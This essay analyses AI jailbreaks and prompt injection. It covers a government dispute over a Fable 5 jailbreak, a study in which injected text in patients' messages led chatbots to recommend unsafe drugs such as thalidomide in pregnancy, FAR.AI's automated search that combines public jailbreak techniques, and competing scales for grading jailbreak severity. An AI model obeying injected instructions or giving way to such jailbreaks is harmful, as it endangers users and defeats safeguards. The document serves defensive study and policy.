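An official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* treats the complaint as a sign that the government might require models to be unhackable before companies offer them abroad. Nobody knows how to meet that standard. Anthropic had said at the launch that it probably could not make any model fully robust, OpenAI has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, and the theorems on filters give further reason to doubt that a useful filter can be perfect.

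Sacks wanted a repair, and no official quoted in these accounts asked for a model that nobody could break. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked one technique, shared its work and promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. In practice, the government accepted a safeguard that could still fail, as long as the company responded to known failures and let the government test its systems.

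More than 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls in an open letter on Sunday, June 14. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. The signers argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but not uniquely good, since competing models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could review code in much the same way. They thought it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders while China's models were only months behind. Stamos told Reuters that regulation had to be based on evidence, clearly defined and consistently applied, and that the government had met none of these standards, according to TechCentral's *US scored 'own goal' with ban on top Anthropic model*.

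Many of the signers use these models at work, which gives them relevant experience and a stake in the outcome. Their comparison with other models is strongest for code review. Kahn points out that Mythos was notable for combining several vulnerabilities into a complete attack without help, and it was the first model to finish both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks. Joshua Saxe, one of the signers, agreed that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs but called it an incremental advance. The disagreement matters less for Amazon's bypass because, as Moussouris described it, the bypass did not enable complete attacks.

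The officials also objected that Anthropic had released Fable before the government could set up the clearinghouse planned in the executive order, although the order was voluntary. Anthropic replied that it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process, but that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if it became the general rule. OpenAI chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6, apparently in response to the episode, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

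### Wrong medical advice on an attacker's instructions

The spies and Amazon's researchers typed their own prompts, but an attacker can also insert instructions into someone else's conversation with a chatbot. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make a chatbot recommend unsafe treatment to a patient.

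The researchers wrote 12 clinical scenarios at several levels of potential harm, covering supplements, opioid prescriptions, drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, and toxic effects on the nervous system. Three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, advised simulated patients over several turns. In half of the 216 conversations, a program inserted the attacker's text into the patient's messages, and the other half served as controls. For most scenarios, the inserted text drew on the details of the conversation. For the most dangerous ones, it supplied made-up evidence in favour of the treatment.

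The researchers judged each attack by the model's recommendation at the fourth turn, the main decision point. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), and its effect lasted into the follow-up in 75 (69.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation every time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations. The attack succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations in the most dangerous scenarios, which included giving a pregnant woman thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects.

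In a smaller test of the leading models of the time on one pregnancy scenario, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all five attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in four of five. A model that fails 55% of the time would still fail in all five attempts in about one of every 20 such tests, so these results show that the larger models were vulnerable but do not rank them.

The study assumes that the attacker can already alter the patient's messages, for example with a malicious browser extension. This attack is harder to arrange than hiding instructions on a web page, but more likely to work. A developer can train a model to distrust web pages, but the model has to treat the patient's messages as coming from the patient. The 94.4% success rate therefore applies only once the messages have been altered, and the study did not estimate how often that happens.

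The models are also old by now, and resistance to prompt injection has improved since, though unevenly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on December 2026 tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers got 15 tries at each task. They compromised Google's two best models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time and the worst model, an open one from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. A weak open model installed in a clinic could be about as vulnerable as the chatbots of 2025. The tests did not cover medical advice, so even a low attack success rate would not show how a model handles invented medical evidence.

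A patient would also have trouble noticing the failure, because they asked the model for an answer they didn't know, and a wrong recommendation is worded as confidently as a correct one. Someone who jailbreaks a model knows that a trick produced the answer and can check it before using it.

### Why stakes change the arithmetic

The harm that a company should expect each day is roughly

conversations × hostile share × success rate × average harm per success

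Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 0.01% of them are hostile, and 3% of the hostile ones succeed. That makes 1,000 hostile conversations and 30 successful attacks a day. A 3% success rate is realistic for a strong model, since it is close to the best results in Gray Swan's tests and to the success rate of Franco's automated attacks against Fable 5. At the rate of the worst model in Gray Swan's tests, the same traffic would produce 943 successful attacks a day.

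The first three factors give the number of successful attacks, but the last one can vary by many orders of magnitude. If all 30 attackers get instructions they could have found in a library, the added harm is close to zero. If each takes over an agent that can spend an average of $2,000 from a customer's account, the loss is $60,000 a day. Business Standard's *Explained* likewise distinguishes a basic chatbot, whose immediate failure is harmful text, from a model connected to other systems.

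Rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm from successful exploits. As an invented example, suppose a service has thirty successful exploits a day, or 10,950 a year, and one in a million leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The chance of such an attack in any year would be about 1.1%, and the expected toll would be about 11 deaths a year, even if the other 999,999 exploits did no harm. A company could watch the service for years, see only trivial misuse and still be running that risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real rate, which is much of the reason experts disagree about how strong safeguards need to be.

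A universal jailbreak can raise the success rate far above 3%. If someone posts one that nearly always works, and the company takes two days to repair the safeguards, the same 1,000 hostile conversations a day produce about 2,000 successes, as many as in two ordinary months. More people would probably try, too. Repairing the safeguards in one day instead of two would prevent about 1,000 successes, whereas halving the ordinary success rate would take more than two months to prevent as many. This favours the monitoring that Anthropic adopted with Fable 5, which involves keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic has also promised a team that watches for reports of new jailbreaks around the clock.

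Averages also hide who the successful attackers are. Thirty successes by bored teenagers and thirty by a state-sponsored group differ in the formula only in the last factor, harm per success. Skilled groups try harder and know how to use the result, so the average harm per success is likely to be higher than it would be if all 1,000 attempts succeeded.

A high-stakes service can be dangerous with much less traffic. If an attacker tampered with one in 10,000 conversations on an imaginary hospital chatbot that handles 20,000 a day, and succeeded 94.4% of the time, as in the medical study, the chatbot would make nearly two unsafe recommendations a day. If a pharmacist reviewed each recommendation before anyone received the drug and caught 95% of the errors, one would get past about every 11 days. Training the model to cut its failure rate from 94.4% to about 5% would have the same effect. The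 pharmacist is probably the easier safeguard to obtain, but people who see almost nothing but good recommendations tend to stop checking carefully. Using both safeguards would reduce the rate to about one error in 200 days, if they fail independently.

An attacker gains little from an agent that can read a calendar but not send messages, even if every prompt injection works. An agent that can approve payments or change a prescription needs limits enforced outside the model, such as a cap on the amount or a second person's approval. Slightly lowering the attack success rate does not make up for missing limits.

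### Attackers can choose another company

The formula describes one company, but an attacker refused by one company's model can try another's. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much this costs. It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, built software to combine them, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one area.

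*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the search found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $58 and $278 each. Random combinations alone produced 63 and 18. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 in spending. FAR.AI calls its method basic, so the zeros for these two models are lower bounds on the number of jailbreaks. The UK institute's experts did find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in tests before its release.

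A company that makes its own model a hundred times harder to break may therefore mostly redirect attackers to a competitor. The public still benefits if the competitor's model is less capable, because attackers get a weaker tool. The size of the benefit depends on the difference in ability between the jailbroken models, which FAR.AI's cost figures do not measure.

### Two scales for grading a jailbreak

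The dispute over Fable 5 lasted weeks, partly because there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft scale when the model returned. It adds up scores on four axes to give a level from 0 to 4, and the company intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

Capability gain gets the top score when the technique produces output at the level of a human expert, or greatly speeds up experts, in areas where misuse would have severe consequences. Output that is often wrong lowers the score, since the attacker then needs the expertise to sort good results from bad. Breadth is the number of distinct targets and tasks the technique works on, with a score of 0 if it works on only one vulnerability. Ease of weaponisation reflects how little effort and skill with language models are needed to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability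 reflects how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, with a full score for anything already public.

Capability gain takes precedence over the other axes, so the Log4Shell jailbreak in Anthropic's example drops from serious in 2021 to level 0 today. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the alternatives available to attackers have changed.

Reviewers might raise a score if a narrow technique uncovered a critical new flaw in common software, if a fix was unlikely soon, or if the technique became more dangerous when combined with another.

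In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called the two frameworks strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved in the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

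| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: attack abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
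| Low end of breadth | Works on one vulnerability | Works on one action or target and cannot be adapted |
| Combination | One sum of all four scores | A severity rating and a likelihood rating, which are then added |
| Result | Level 0 to 4 | Low to critical |
| No capability gain | Scoring stops at level 0 | Ordinary policies and security ratings apply |

The Forum separates how bad a jailbreak is from how likely someone is to use it. On Anthropic's scale, a devastating technique that only specialists could find could have the same total as a modest one that anyone can look up, though the two call for different responses. The Forum also uses capability gain to set a lower and an upper limit on the rest of the rating, which should prevent a technique with little gain from rating as critical just because it is easy.

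The more important difference is in the top scores for capability gain. Anthropic measures the output against human experts, while the Forum measures it against the same model without safeguards. The Forum's test is easier for a developer to run, since it can switch off its own safeguards. But a complete jailbreak of a mediocre model would reach the Forum's top score on that test while offering nothing beyond existing tools, so reviewers also have to apply the comparison with other tools, presumably first.

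The score for Amazon's bypass depends heavily on that comparison. On Anthropic's evidence, its capability gain is 0, which puts it at level 0. If reviewers decided that it gave attackers even a slight gain, the other scores would count. The technique was reported in the news and took one plain request, so it would score high on discoverability, and perhaps on ease of weaponisation too. A one-point increase in capability gain could therefore raise the total by several points.

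Demonstrations by responsible researchers also tend to understate the gain. Researchers who report a jailbreak have good reasons to try it on known vulnerabilities, as Amazon did, because finding new ones in other people's software could do harm. But existing tools can usually find known vulnerabilities, so such a demonstration will tend to score 0. Reviewers could instead run the technique on a private set of flaws that weaker models have failed to find, and neither scale is of much use without a test like that.

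A falling score can also mean that the world has become more dangerous. If a competitor's jailbroken model can do the same job for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 helps an attacker less than before, so its score drops. The score correctly reflects that one more jailbreak adds little harm, but it doesn't count the benefit of safeguards that would work if every company had them. If several companies each measured their own failures against the others' weak products, all of them could score low while attackers had everything they needed.

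Both scales cover only hacking, so the medical attack would not register on either. That attack harms the user through false advice, not by giving the attacker new capabilities. Attacks that work through users' feedback would be just as hard to place on these scales.

### Letting developers grade their own failures

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, and his co-authors describe his dealings with many developers as an outside tester. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and never guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks on Fable 5.

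A severity scale could make this better or worse. It gives researchers specific claims to contest, such as the list of tools in the comparison, where previously a company could just call a finding minor. It also lets the company put an official-looking number on its own judgement. The wording leaves room for choice at each step, since reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a significant speed-up for experts. The prospect of export controls gives companies another reason to want a low score.

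Software security uses a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of such scoring. Software makers also often rate their own flaws, but anyone with a copy of the program can reproduce a flaw and publish a different rating. An outsider who disputes the rating of a jailbreak on a hosted model has to test a system that the company can change at any time. They also can't compare it with the same model running without safeguards, as the Forum's top score requires.

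For the same reason, developers need to take part in the grading. They have the logs and the unprotected model, and they can measure what a jailbreak enables. The government had none of this when it ordered the shutdown because of Amazon's report. Stamos said, based on conversations with the people involved, that Anthropic and the party that reported the problem disagreed about how serious it was. An independent grader with full access could have settled the question, possibly within days, and its answer would have been more credible than Anthropic's statement or the officials' assertion.

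Independent testing is growing. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a minimum standard, a set of known attacks that a leading model should withstand. A company cannot pass it by rating its own failures leniently. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. These tests measure how easily a model breaks, but a severity rating also needs an estimate of what the attacker gains.

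Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. The promise is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. If it wrongly rated a significant jailbreak at level 0, the government might never learn of it.
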